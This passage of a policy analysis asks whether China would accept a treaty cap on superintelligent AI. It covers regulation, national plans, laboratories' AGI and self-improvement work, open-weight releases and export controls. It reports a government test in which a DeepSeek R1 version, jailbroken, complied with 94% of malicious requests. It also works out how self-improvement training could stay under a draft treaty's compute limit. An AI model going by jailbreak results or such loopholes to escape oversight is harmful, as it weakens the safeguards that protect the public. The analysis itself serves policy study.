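| Ethics review of research (2023) | Yes | Partly |
| Labelling rules (2025) | Yes | No |
| Rule on AI companions (2026) | Yes | No |
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law (2026) | It adds no duty to breach | Only in general terms |
| Guidelines on agents (2026) | Not by themselves | Partly |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024 to 2026) | No | Yes |
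| Shanghai AI Laboratory's red lines (2025) | No | Yes |

The measures that carry penalties mostly concern content and consumers, while those on extreme risk are mostly advisory. The partial exception is the trial system of ethics review that the science ministry and other agencies introduced in 2023. It covers research as well as products, but sets no limit on how powerful a model may become. It requires a second review by outside experts for highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health, and for algorithms that could mobilise public opinion.

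China still has no national AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that on 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up work on a comprehensive one. In 2025, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observed that the Cyberspace Administration was in no hurry to issue more binding rules after the generative AI measures, and was using the AI Safety Governance Framework to keep its influence instead.

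### The cost the Party accepted in 2020 and 2021

The best evidence that Beijing is willing to hurt its own companies comes from outside AI. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market debut of Ant Group, the payments company, two days before trading began. Ant had expected to raise about $34 billion, more than any company had raised in a debut before. Its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised China's financial regulators a few days earlier.

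Other actions followed over the next two years:

- The competition regulator fined the online retailer Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) in April 2021.
- The Cyberspace Administration ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi in July 2021, days after Didi listed in New York, and later fined it 8 billion yuan.
- The government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects in July 2021. The largest tutoring company, New Oriental, dismissed 60,000 people.

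When Beijing restricted Chinese technology companies, investors cut the companies' value by more than $1 trillion. Few governments would have accepted that loss, and Beijing's acceptance of it shows that it can be willing to restrain a profitable industry.

The crackdown is weaker evidence than it seems that Beijing would accept a cap on AI. The leadership did not consider payments, shopping and tutoring decisive for national power, and officials wanted money and engineers to move from those industries into chips and AI. The campaign also increased the Party's control over the companies. A binding limit would require Beijing to give up strength in a field it considers strategic and to accept a constraint from outside, which nobody has seen it do for AI safety.

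Some restrictions in 2026 fall on AI companies. In a weekly review for Trivium China, Schaefer described tighter regulation, a willingness to slow model releases and a hard line on importing Nvidia chips, which he attributed to a government that expects the contest to last a decade. In October, officials proposed export controls on top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents, chip design and large computing clusters, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). Chinese companies would lose foreign business under these controls, but they could keep building the technology at home. In July, when such controls were still a rumour, Arcesati wrote in the DigiChina collection that it was unclear whether Beijing's motive was fear of misaligned AI or of leaking know-how.

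### Uneven enforcement and retreats

Concordia AI's 2025 report on AI safety in China described enforcement by the Cyberspace Administration and the science ministry as campaign-style, selective and uneven. In a campaign, officials pursue a problem hard for a few months on orders from above, then turn to something else. Companies learn to keep quiet until the campaign ends. A cap on training would need steady enforcement, since one undetected training run while enforcement was slack could be enough to breach it.

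Local governments add to the problem because they want the investment and prestige that laboratories and data centres bring. During the air pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, officials in some industrial provinces under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed them. But unlike the pollution rules, which covered thousands of factories, an AI cap would apply to a few laboratories and large data centres, and Beijing could monitor these sites directly if it wanted to.

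Beijing also relaxes rules when they threaten growth. The April 2023 draft of the generative AI measures would have made companies guarantee that training data and answers were true. Under the final version, published three months later, they only had to take effective steps to improve accuracy. The State Council put an AI law on its agenda in 2023 and 2024 but dropped it in 2025. The 2026 rule on AI companions, which bans virtual partners for minors, was also softer than its draft in several respects. Leaders began promising support to the big internet companies in spring 2022, when the economy was slowing, and in February 2025 Xi invited Ma to a meeting with entrepreneurs.

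None of these retreats changed the core political rules. Companies still have to pass the content tests, and Beijing has not loosened them to help a laboratory catch up with OpenAI. This suggests that the Party holds firm when it believes its power is at stake. The argument from fear therefore holds only if the leadership sees uncontrollable AI as the same kind of threat as subversion, and the binding rules do not yet treat it that way.

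### From controlling companies to accepting a cap

The filing system and the crackdown show that Beijing could probably make Chinese laboratories obey a limit. That addresses the worry that the companies would defy their government, but not the claim that Beijing itself would cheat, because it could use the same power to order a laboratory to continue in secret.

Willingness is harder to infer. In the calculation given earlier, the risk at which a government should join its rival in stopping depends on how *C*, the harm from losing control, compares with *W*, the value of winning. The Party's determination to stay in power makes *C* enormous, as advocates point out, but it also makes *W* enormous, because an AI that did what the Party wanted would help it censor, watch the population, run the economy and strengthen the armed forces, which made "intelligentisation" a formal aim in 2019. If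 that determination doubles both *C* and *W*, the threshold does not change.

The answer then depends on how likely the leadership thinks loss of control is. CNA, the Singaporean broadcaster, reported in September 2026 that Chinese policymakers largely saw AI as powerful but governable. Policymakers with that view would respond to danger by supervising AI more closely. Some scholars want the state to go further. In a June 2026 Tsinghua University collection, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Lu Chuanying argues that the state must do more than support or regulate AGI, because the technology is too uncertain and expensive. That would put the Party in charge of building AGI, which could ease a fear of losing control without any cap.

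A treaty would also take away Beijing's freedom to tighten a rule one year and loosen it the next, as it has done repeatedly. If the treaty gave American officials a say over Chinese training runs, the Party could see signing as a loss of control in itself. The fear of losing control that advocates rely on would then be a reason to refuse those terms.

The planned AI law will be a better test of the advocates' inference than anything so far. The inference will be much stronger if the law makes companies report large training runs for models they do not intend to release, or forbids some kinds of automated AI research without approval, because Beijing will then have restricted capability at home for its own reasons. If the law extends the filing system and does not restrict research, it will fit the pattern of the past four years.

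## What the state and the leading laboratories are trying to build

If China's government does not want to build superintelligence, it would give up little by promising not to. Since 2017 it has published three national plans that are about AI or discuss it at length, and they focus mostly on putting AI to use. But the heads of several leading Chinese laboratories say they are working towards AGI, and in 2026 Zhipu and Tencent announced work on AI that trains or improves itself.

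### Three national plans

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) contains the goal that Western commentators quote most often, to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The plan set numerical targets for the size of China's core AI industry, which was to exceed 400 billion yuan by 2025 and 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) by 2030. The industry passed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), a team from *Qiushi*'s economics desk and a government research institute. If officials still count the industry in the same way, China met the 2030 target five years early without building AGI. The plan also called for a "first-mover advantage" and listed national defence among the uses of AI, but it set no measurable target for how capable an AI system should become.

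In August 2025 the State Council issued its AI Plus policy, which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The devices include AI-powered phones and connected cars, so China could make a lot of progress towards these targets with ordinary products.

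Gong Ke, who directs an institute for AI strategy at Nankai University, said at Davos in January 2026 that the AI Plus document does not mention AGI or chips (transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*). He was right about AGI, but the document, issued by the State Council, supports "breakthrough innovation in AI chips" and faster progress on very large computing clusters, which a country would also need for frontier models.

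China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026. In it, the government promises to encourage work on agents, robots and other kinds of AI "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI" (*15th Five-Year Plan 2026–2030*, English translation). Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) called the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

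The Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The Politburo used it in spring 2023, and a People's Daily article soon explained that it referred to systems able to do many tasks. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab thinks the milder translation is no longer accurate. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian points out that the plan's next sentence deals separately with general-purpose large models and uses a different term for them. This is a good argument, although the drafters did not define either term.

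"Exploring pathways" is still a weak commitment. The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* notes that AGI gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, and concludes that the drafters probably don't understand what it would mean. Caixin Global's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". Elsewhere the drafters promise a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", listed alongside projects such as a deep-sea space station. They also promise feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which means the government has not yet decided to build them.

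The planners kept their strongest language for weak links in China's supply chains. The translated plan applies the phrase "unconventional measures" to chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI developers would benefit from better chips and software, but AI itself appears in the following section, where the government promises to "strengthen strategic technology deployment". Some coverage made the plan sound more urgent about AI. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) used a similar phrase, reporting a pledge of "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields.

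### Money for applications and money for the frontier

Spending is harder to fake than a stated plan. The Chinese figures below come from ChinaTalk, a newsletter that staged a debate in early 2025 on whether China was racing to AGI. The American figure comes from a 2026 Brookings commentary, *China is running multiple AI races*.

| Who is spending | Announced sum | Average per year | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
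| Bank of China, a state bank (January 2025) | 1 trillion yuan over five years | $28 billion | Chips, data and algorithms, but also robots, biomanufacturing and new materials |
| Alibaba (early 2025) | 380 billion yuan over three years | $17.5 billion | Cloud and AI hardware |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft (2026) | $650 billion in one year | $650 billion | AI, including large data centres |

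The two Chinese programmes together come to about 7% of what the four American companies announced for 2026. The comparison exaggerates the gap because it leaves out other big Chinese spenders, such as ByteDance and Tencent, and sets 2025 announcements against a 2026 budget. It also compares a state bank with private companies, so it doesn't measure how much each government wants AGI.

Beijing's funding for general AI is more informative, and it was small. After the 2017 plan, the government spent about $300 million on an AI "megaproject" that ended up funding dozens of small research projects. After the Politburo's statement in 2023, the industry ministry invited proposals on "AGI" in a funding round that also covered the metaverse. The projects were meant to have data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000 chips.

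China may have spent little because it could not buy enough good chips. ChinaTalk's sceptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them across small clusters, many of them underused. A government determined to reach AGI would probably have gathered some of those chips in one place. That scattering is fairly strong evidence about Beijing's priorities in 2024 but weaker evidence about its priorities in 2026, because planners are now studying very large clusters.

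### What the laboratories' leaders want

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said "Our destination is AGI". According to Qian, DeepSeek has bet on three routes: mathematics and code, natural language, and multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text. When ChinaTalk's debate appeared, all of DeepSeek's money came from its parent company, High-Flyer, so Liang had no outside investors pressing for quick profits.

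Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, said in early 2025 that the company's "ultimate goal is to achieve AGI", which Wu defined as AI able to perform more than 80% of human capabilities. Wu argued that because wages make up about half of the world's economic output, a company that could replace most human work would create the world's largest industry. That September, at Alibaba's annual cloud conference, Wu called AGI only a starting point and said that the final goal was a superintelligence that improves itself and surpasses people. A treaty limiting superintelligent AI would forbid building such a system.

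Zhipu has had AGI as its long-term goal since its founding, according to Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*. The interview describes a common definition of AGI as AI that reaches average human performance across a wide range of abilities. Such a system would be much less capable than a superintelligence, so a company could build one without breaking a treaty that banned only superintelligence. The founders of Moonshot and MiniMax have also embraced AGI. Moonshot's Yang Zhilin called it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years".

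Executives gain from saying such things, since grand aims attract investors and engineers. Zhipu's chief executive described a path to AGI in an interview shortly before the company sold shares to the public. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines “Touch High” plan for AGI research* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's founder, Tang Jie, told employees in an internal letter that it would concentrate on AGI research instead of short-term commercial returns. That decision may have been riskier for Zhipu than the interview, since investors in a newly listed company may not welcome it.

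### Chinese work on AI that improves itself

Tang's letter listed long tasks, autonomous agents, "fully self-training" and "extreme safety governance" as four priorities. Taken literally, full self-training would remove people from the process that produces the next model. Treaty advocates fear that goal, but they would want the research into how models reach their decisions, which Tang singled out as a major part of the safety work.

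Tencent has been more open about recursive self-improvement. On 21 July 2026 it released Hyra-1.0, a research agent that proposes solutions, tests them and uses the results to look for better ones. 凤凰网科技's *腾讯发布科学发现智能体Hyra-1.0* (2026) ("Tencent releases scientific discovery agent Hyra-1.0") reports that Hyra found a way to train a small language model to a standard level in 76.4 seconds, a record. It also beat the best known results on 29 of 55 open mathematical problems. The training record is more relevant to binding limits, because MIRI's draft treaty would ban research that makes AI training much more efficient.

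Tencent's Hunyuan team then released a preview of its Hy4 model, the first that the team said had taken part in its own development throughout. In October the same team published a method called Terminal-RSI, which trains a model to do engineering work by typing commands into a computer. 字母榜's *用阿里当基座，腾讯混元实现了“小RSI”* (2026) ("With Alibaba as the base, Tencent's Hunyuan achieves 'little RSI'") explains the first stage of the method:

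1. The model attempts many tasks in sealed test environments, and the team keeps only the attempts that pass every automatic check.
2. The model turns each success into a written set of instructions.
3. A separate agent reads the instructions and rejects any that give away the answer.
4. The model repeats the task from the instructions in a fresh environment, and must pass the checks again.

A refining stage follows, and the team runs the whole cycle twice. They started with a 27-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that scored zero on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a demanding test of such work. After training, it scored 19.84%, level with GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The team tried the method on only this one fairly small model, and nobody knows yet whether it would work on a large one such as Hy4. The method also depends on tasks that a computer can mark, and much of AI research can't be marked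 that way.

Even so, the method shows a gap in a treaty built on compute. MIRI's draft would allow up to 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a developer could train a model of 27 billion parameters on about 600 billion more tokens before reaching the limit:

10²³ ÷ (6 × 2.7 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 6 × 10¹¹ tokens

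That is probably more than a method like Terminal-RSI needs, so the compute limit alone would not stop this kind of work. Inspectors would have to rely on the draft's restrictions on research, which are harder to enforce.

Other Chinese developers are also working towards AI that improves itself. Qian writes that the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute fed records of its agents' work back into training, and that its system found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of its new code, four months before Anthropic gave a similar figure. In June, *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to catch up with Anthropic on self-improving AI.

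Qian noticed that neither MiniMax nor the Shanghai institute used the words "recursive self-improvement", and warned that foreigners who look for American terms would miss what Chinese laboratories were doing. By July, Tencent was using the term in its publicity. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* reports that Tencent plans to develop a much bigger model next.

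### The case that Beijing is not racing to AGI

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, describes China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". In *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), he says that Beijing takes AI very seriously but wants to spread it throughout the economy, from factories to drug discovery, much as it once spread the internet. R. David Edelman of MIT, who appeared with Chan, said that American laboratories were "chasing the prize" while China's government and laboratories were pursuing applications. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* made a similar argument in September 2025, and the German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* found the same emphasis on wide deployment in the Five-Year Plan.

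The plans, the state's spending and some of Beijing's other choices support the view that it is not racing to build AGI. In 2023 the government made Baidu wait months for permission to offer its chatbot to the public, which would be odd if it were in a race. China's leaders also have more immediate problems for AI to solve, such as a shrinking workforce. In early 2025 ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic in its debate had made the stronger case, especially on government policy, and found no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon.

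Chan's description fits the government better than the laboratories. Chan says even the Chinese founders who talk about AGI mostly do not treat it as their overriding goal, but Tang's letter and Tencent's announcements came within four months of that remark. The public evidence would not reveal a secret military programme.

### The case that Beijing is racing, or soon will be

People who expect a race point first to the fact that AGI was missing from AI Plus in August 2025 but appeared in a national plan seven months later. Qian traces some of the plan's language to scientists who want AGI. One of them, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed Xi and the Politburo at their AI study session in April 2025. Three months later, Zheng told the Shanghai AI conference that AI systems should use the results of their actions to refine their own behaviour.

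The laboratories could also take the country into a race that the leadership never formally chose. State-backed laboratories already use AI Plus to justify research aimed at AGI, according to Qian, so some of the money meant for applications goes to that research instead. Beijing could stop this work, but it would first have to recognise it as unwanted.

The other argument is historical. In the 1950s and 1960s, when China was very poor, its leaders concentrated scientists and money on nuclear weapons and rockets. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and launched a satellite in 1970. The Party still celebrates the effort as "two bombs, one satellite". The 2017 planners praised the socialist system's ability to "concentrate forces", and the 2026 plan includes a promise to improve a "new whole-of-nation system" for technology.

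Xi has invoked that effort in general terms, but ChinaTalk found no sign in 2025 that he had applied it to AGI. In each earlier case, another country had already shown that the technology could be built. The history is therefore better evidence that China would mobilise quickly after an American breakthrough than that it is mobilising now.

Qian takes a position between the two camps, calling Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". Many Chinese scientists think that general intelligence requires a body, so that AI can act in the physical world and learn from the results. This theory also has practical appeal for China, which has many factories and robots but too few advanced chips. If Beijing did decide to race, Qian expects it to take this slower route rather than pursue the software-driven intelligence explosion that American laboratories anticipate. But Tencent's recent work looks more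 like the American route, and the government may follow whichever produces results.

### Calls for speed and doubts about the boom

Party outlets have carried many calls for faster AI development. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a computer scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the People's Daily that the world was moving from weak to strong AI, and called the technology a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". Guo and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that China was at a critical moment for moving from "running alongside" its rivals to leading them. They praised a laboratory whose model had improved at programming by criticising its own work without human help. But, in line with the diffusion argument, they thought the country with the richest uses for AI would hold the initiative.

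In May, Yu Xiaohui (2026) wrote in *Qiushi* that AI was moving from "passive training" to "self-evolution", and that Chinese teams could often catch up on key technologies within one or two generations of models. Yu heads CAICT, the think tank that had ranked the risk from AGI as a medium-to-low priority six months earlier. Yu's evidence for "self-evolution" was mostly that leading developers now update their models every few weeks, which is different from AI designing its successors. Yu also wrote that larger inputs were bringing smaller gains in performance. The risks Yu described were mainly leaked data, insecure agents and lost jobs.

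Other members of the Chinese elite doubt the boom or its goal. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, has said that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, thinks China should use AI for practical problems and leave questions about superhuman intelligence to the Americans. Gong Ke also puts practical use first. Xi asked in July 2025 whether every province really needed to invest in AI, computing power and electric cars. He was complaining about waste, but a leader urging the whole country towards AGI would not talk that way. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati describes an "all-in embrace" of AI that includes "a lot of hype".

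Such doubts can fade quickly. In 2024 Allen Zhu Xiaohu, a prominent Chinese investor, called believers in AGI delusional, but in February 2025 he said that DeepSeek was "almost making me believe in AGI".

### Why neither answer settles the objection

If Chan is right about the government, Beijing could give up superintelligence and keep nearly everything it has planned for. It could probably reach 90% adoption by 2030 with existing models or modest improvements on them, so it would lose little under a cap set well above today's models. It would lose more under a cap as low as the one in MIRI's draft, because Chinese companies could not replace their best models with larger ones.

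But a government that does not believe in superintelligence also has little reason to negotiate about it. Data-centre inspections, a chip register and limits on chip design would burden a state just as much even if it never meant to build the forbidden system. In return, Beijing would get protection from a danger it considered remote. It might suspect Washington of using that danger to hold back ordinary Chinese industry, and it could reasonably ask for something valuable, such as access to chips, in exchange for signing.

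If Beijing came to believe in superintelligence, it could race to build it or seek limits on it, depending on how likely the leadership thought loss of control was. The leaders would race if they accepted Wu's account of the world's largest industry and were confident that the Party could govern the technology, but they would have a reason to seek limits if they were persuaded by the warning in *Qiushi* in November 2026. They might do neither until an American breakthrough forced them to choose. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, warned in December 2025 that the later a country comes to AGI, the more it must pay to catch up, and that this could be dangerous.

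The theory that AI needs a body would complicate the terms of a treaty. If robots learning in factories are a route to AGI, a ban on every route would interfere with the industrial programme Beijing cares about most. A cap on training compute would mostly avoid this problem, since it would restrict only the largest training runs.

ChinaTalk wrote that it would suggest a race had begun if the government or major investors concentrated resources while changing their public tone. The tone has shifted a little since then, but the very large clusters are still in feasibility studies. A decision to build one for a national AGI project would be much stronger evidence of a race than the half-sentence in the Five-Year Plan. It would also give the officials and companies involved a reason to oppose a cap, so Beijing would probably find a cap easier to accept before that decision.

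## Open-weight model releases as evidence of priorities

Since January 2025, Chinese companies have published many of their best models for anyone to download. A government racing for sole possession of the most powerful AI would normally want its companies to keep such models to themselves. What the releases imply for a treaty depends on why the companies publish their models and whether they will stop once they catch up with American companies.

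### What a release gives away

Releasing a model's weights means publishing the numbers, called parameters, that training produced. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. Stored at half a byte each, as in an earlier Moonshot model, they would take up about 1.4 terabytes and fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Running the model is harder. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to work at full capacity.

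Once people download an open-weight model, its developer can't see how they use their copies or make them switch to a corrected version. Companies have far more control over closed models, because users reach them through the company's servers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, and later lifted the restrictions, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). If Beijing had wanted the same restrictions on Kimi K3 that August, Moonshot could have shut down its own service but could not have retrieved the copies people had already downloaded.

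Moonshot kept its chips, training data and researchers, so people who downloaded Kimi K3 got a finished model but not the means to build the next one.

### The main releases since DeepSeek R1

In late 2022, the United States restricted chip sales to China, and less than two months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Chinese laboratories hurried to produce their own language models, and many started from Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI. By 2025 they were publishing models that competed with the best American ones.

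| Model | Weights released | Parameters | Standing against American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion | Close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and code, four months after o1's preview |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | April 2025 | Up to 235 billion | Close to OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini in Alibaba's own tests |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 1 trillion | Behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on coding |
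| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 671 billion | Nearly level with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 on reasoning |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Three points behind Claude Fable 5 on a combined index |

The index in the last row comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models and combines the results into one score. Cross (2026) also reports in *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index* that Kimi K3 cost about a fifth as much to use as Claude Fable 5. DeepSeek had also released its V4 model by August 2026.

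On 23 October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with 3 trillion parameters, and promised to release the weights on 4 November. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the model scored above DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same index.

### How many months behind

Estimates of how far Chinese AI models lag behind American ones range from weeks to about seven months. The longest estimate, from the American research group Epoch AI, has the clearest method. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one scale and measures how long it takes for the first Chinese model to match each American high point. In January 2026, it reported that the lag had averaged seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

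Shorter estimates appeared later in the year. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, says that the gap has narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three, but doesn't explain how it was measured. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reports that after Kimi K3 appeared, some analysts thought the gap could fall to "weeks". EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* gives a measured figure of 93 days, but this is only the time Kimi K3.1 Pro took to reach the level one American closed model had set on one index.

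The short estimates of China's lag probably understate it, because they compare publicly available models and American laboratories sometimes hold back their strongest models for months. Some Chinese performance may also come from distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale, though Brookings considers it only part of the explanation. A laboratory that relied on distillation could stay close behind the leading models without being able to surpass them.

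The gap can also widen again. Kimi K3 was three points behind the best American model on the Artificial Analysis index, but by early December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind. Artificial Analysis sometimes changes its tests, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable. A reasonable estimate of the lag in general ability at the end of 2026 is three to seven months, and the lag is probably longer in some fields, such as hacking.

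### Why companies publish and officials approve

Chinese companies have ordinary commercial reasons for giving models away. According to Graylin, Alibaba released its Qwen models to bring customers to its cloud service, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted developers to build on its products. Webster adds that start-ups need investors' attention, and that companies short of chips struggle to serve many users while training their next model. If other people run the model on their own machines, the developer gets the publicity without paying for the computing.

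The strategy has worked. By the time Graylin wrote, users had downloaded Qwen models more than 700 million times, and developers had made over 180,000 variants. Fortune (2026) reported that in one week in June 2026, the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were all Chinese.

Graylin argues that openness came from competition between companies, not from a state plan. Neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. Officials have encouraged openness since then. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, pays a company 1 million yuan for making a model open source, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*. It pays five times as much for AI products used in manufacturing and heavy industry, which fits the national emphasis on putting AI to use.

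Beijing also gains the influence abroad that Schaefer described, since developers who build on Qwen may later buy Chinese cloud services. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), published in the Party-owned Global Times, presented Kimi K3 as a member of the "China team" and praised its open-weight release.

Xi's endorsement of open source in July 2026 is weaker evidence of a deliberate choice than it looks. Webster traces Xi's phrase to the 2017 AI plan, which predates large language models, and where the phrase referred to open software in general.

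### Does openness rule out a race?

A state that expected superintelligence to bring a decisive and lasting advantage would have good reason to stop these releases, since American companies can use them too. The American coding company Cursor, for example, built one of its models on Kimi K2.5. Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing, as Webster points out, but it has let them continue for almost two years. So either the leadership does not see the models as steps towards a decisive weapon, or it thinks spreading them is worth more than withholding them.

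Open-weight releases are only moderate evidence against a race now. Chinese companies have mostly given away abilities that American laboratories already had, so there was no monopoly to protect. Openness could even help China compete in a race, because cheap Chinese models take revenue from the American companies that spend most on the frontier. *Two Loops* (2026), from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, calls it an open question whether China's approach is a real preference or an adaptation to having fewer chips.

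Public releases also do not show what a laboratory keeps private. When officials discussed limits on foreign access with companies in the summer of 2026, the talks covered unreleased models. If a Chinese laboratory built a system that could speed up its own research, its record of publishing earlier models would be weak evidence of whether it would publish that one.

### What safety tests have found

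Open release could also mean that Beijing does not much care what foreigners do with Chinese AI. American tests have found weak safeguards in some of the models. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that, when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals), a version of DeepSeek R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

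The difference is large, but an open model's capabilities are a better measure of its danger than its refusal rate, because a determined user can remove the refusals. On 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, CAISI and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). One of the benchmarks, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

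Webster infers that Chinese officials did not regard the release of Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 or Zhipu's GLM-5.2 as an unacceptable risk. The test results make that judgement easier to understand, because a criminal with access to a leading American model would have had little use for Kimi K3. However, few criminals can use the American models without the developer monitoring them.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change officials' minds, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely enough to trace anyone who used an open model to organise people. Attacks on Chinese computer systems are more likely to do so. If a future Kimi model scored 76% and Beijing still let Moonshot publish it, the case that Beijing is indifferent would be much stronger.

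### Signs that China may hold models back

Some Chinese companies already keep their strongest models closed. ByteDance has not released the weights of the model behind Doubao, a chatbot with more than 100 million daily users. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, the largest model in that series, when it launched in September 2025, and Graylin describes a continuing argument inside the company over whether to prioritize spreading its models or protecting its revenue. A company with plenty of paying customers has less to gain from giving a model away, so more companies may close their best models as they grow.

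Officials began discussing restrictions in June 2026. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) had attended meetings about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models. The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed Beijing. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* cautioned that nothing was settled. The ideas ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, and the only written proposal came from a meeting of legal scholars.

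On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft much closer to the light end of the range. It would add 23 AI technologies to the list of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) gives the thresholds for large models, as described by a social media account linked to the state broadcaster: more than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability in the world's top ten. Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold.

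| What a company wants to do | Treatment in the October draft |
|---|---|
| Export technology for generating malicious code, or a model trained on China's "core data" | Banned |
| Install a restricted model on a foreign customer's own machines | Licence needed |
| Publish restricted technology as open source | Near-automatic licence |
| Let foreigners use a restricted model through an app, a website or the developer's servers | Not covered |
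| Share technology that is already public | Not covered |

The second and third rows are hard to explain as safety measures, because a company would find it easier to give a powerful model to everyone in the world than to install it privately for one foreign bank. They make more sense as a way to protect valuable know-how while keeping the benefits of openness. The ban on exporting malicious-code technology does limit dangerous capabilities, and China's commerce ministry justified it partly by the risk that "non-state actors" might get hold of such tools.

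The ministry also said that the controls would guard against *jishu shikong*, which Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) translates as "losing control over technologies". But the ministry used the phrase to explain new controls on medical and solar technology as well as AI. Solar technology poses no risk of escaping human control, so the phrase here mainly means technology getting into the wrong hands. Elsewhere in the same statement, the ministry did say that AI must remain under human control.

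Officials applied the temporary registration rules quickly. Within six days, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received permission to publish and license their technology abroad, according to the account Stan cites. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 weights became public the same week. By 4 December EconoTimes was ranking Kimi K3.1 Pro among the strongest open-weight models, so the draft had evidently not kept it from foreign users.

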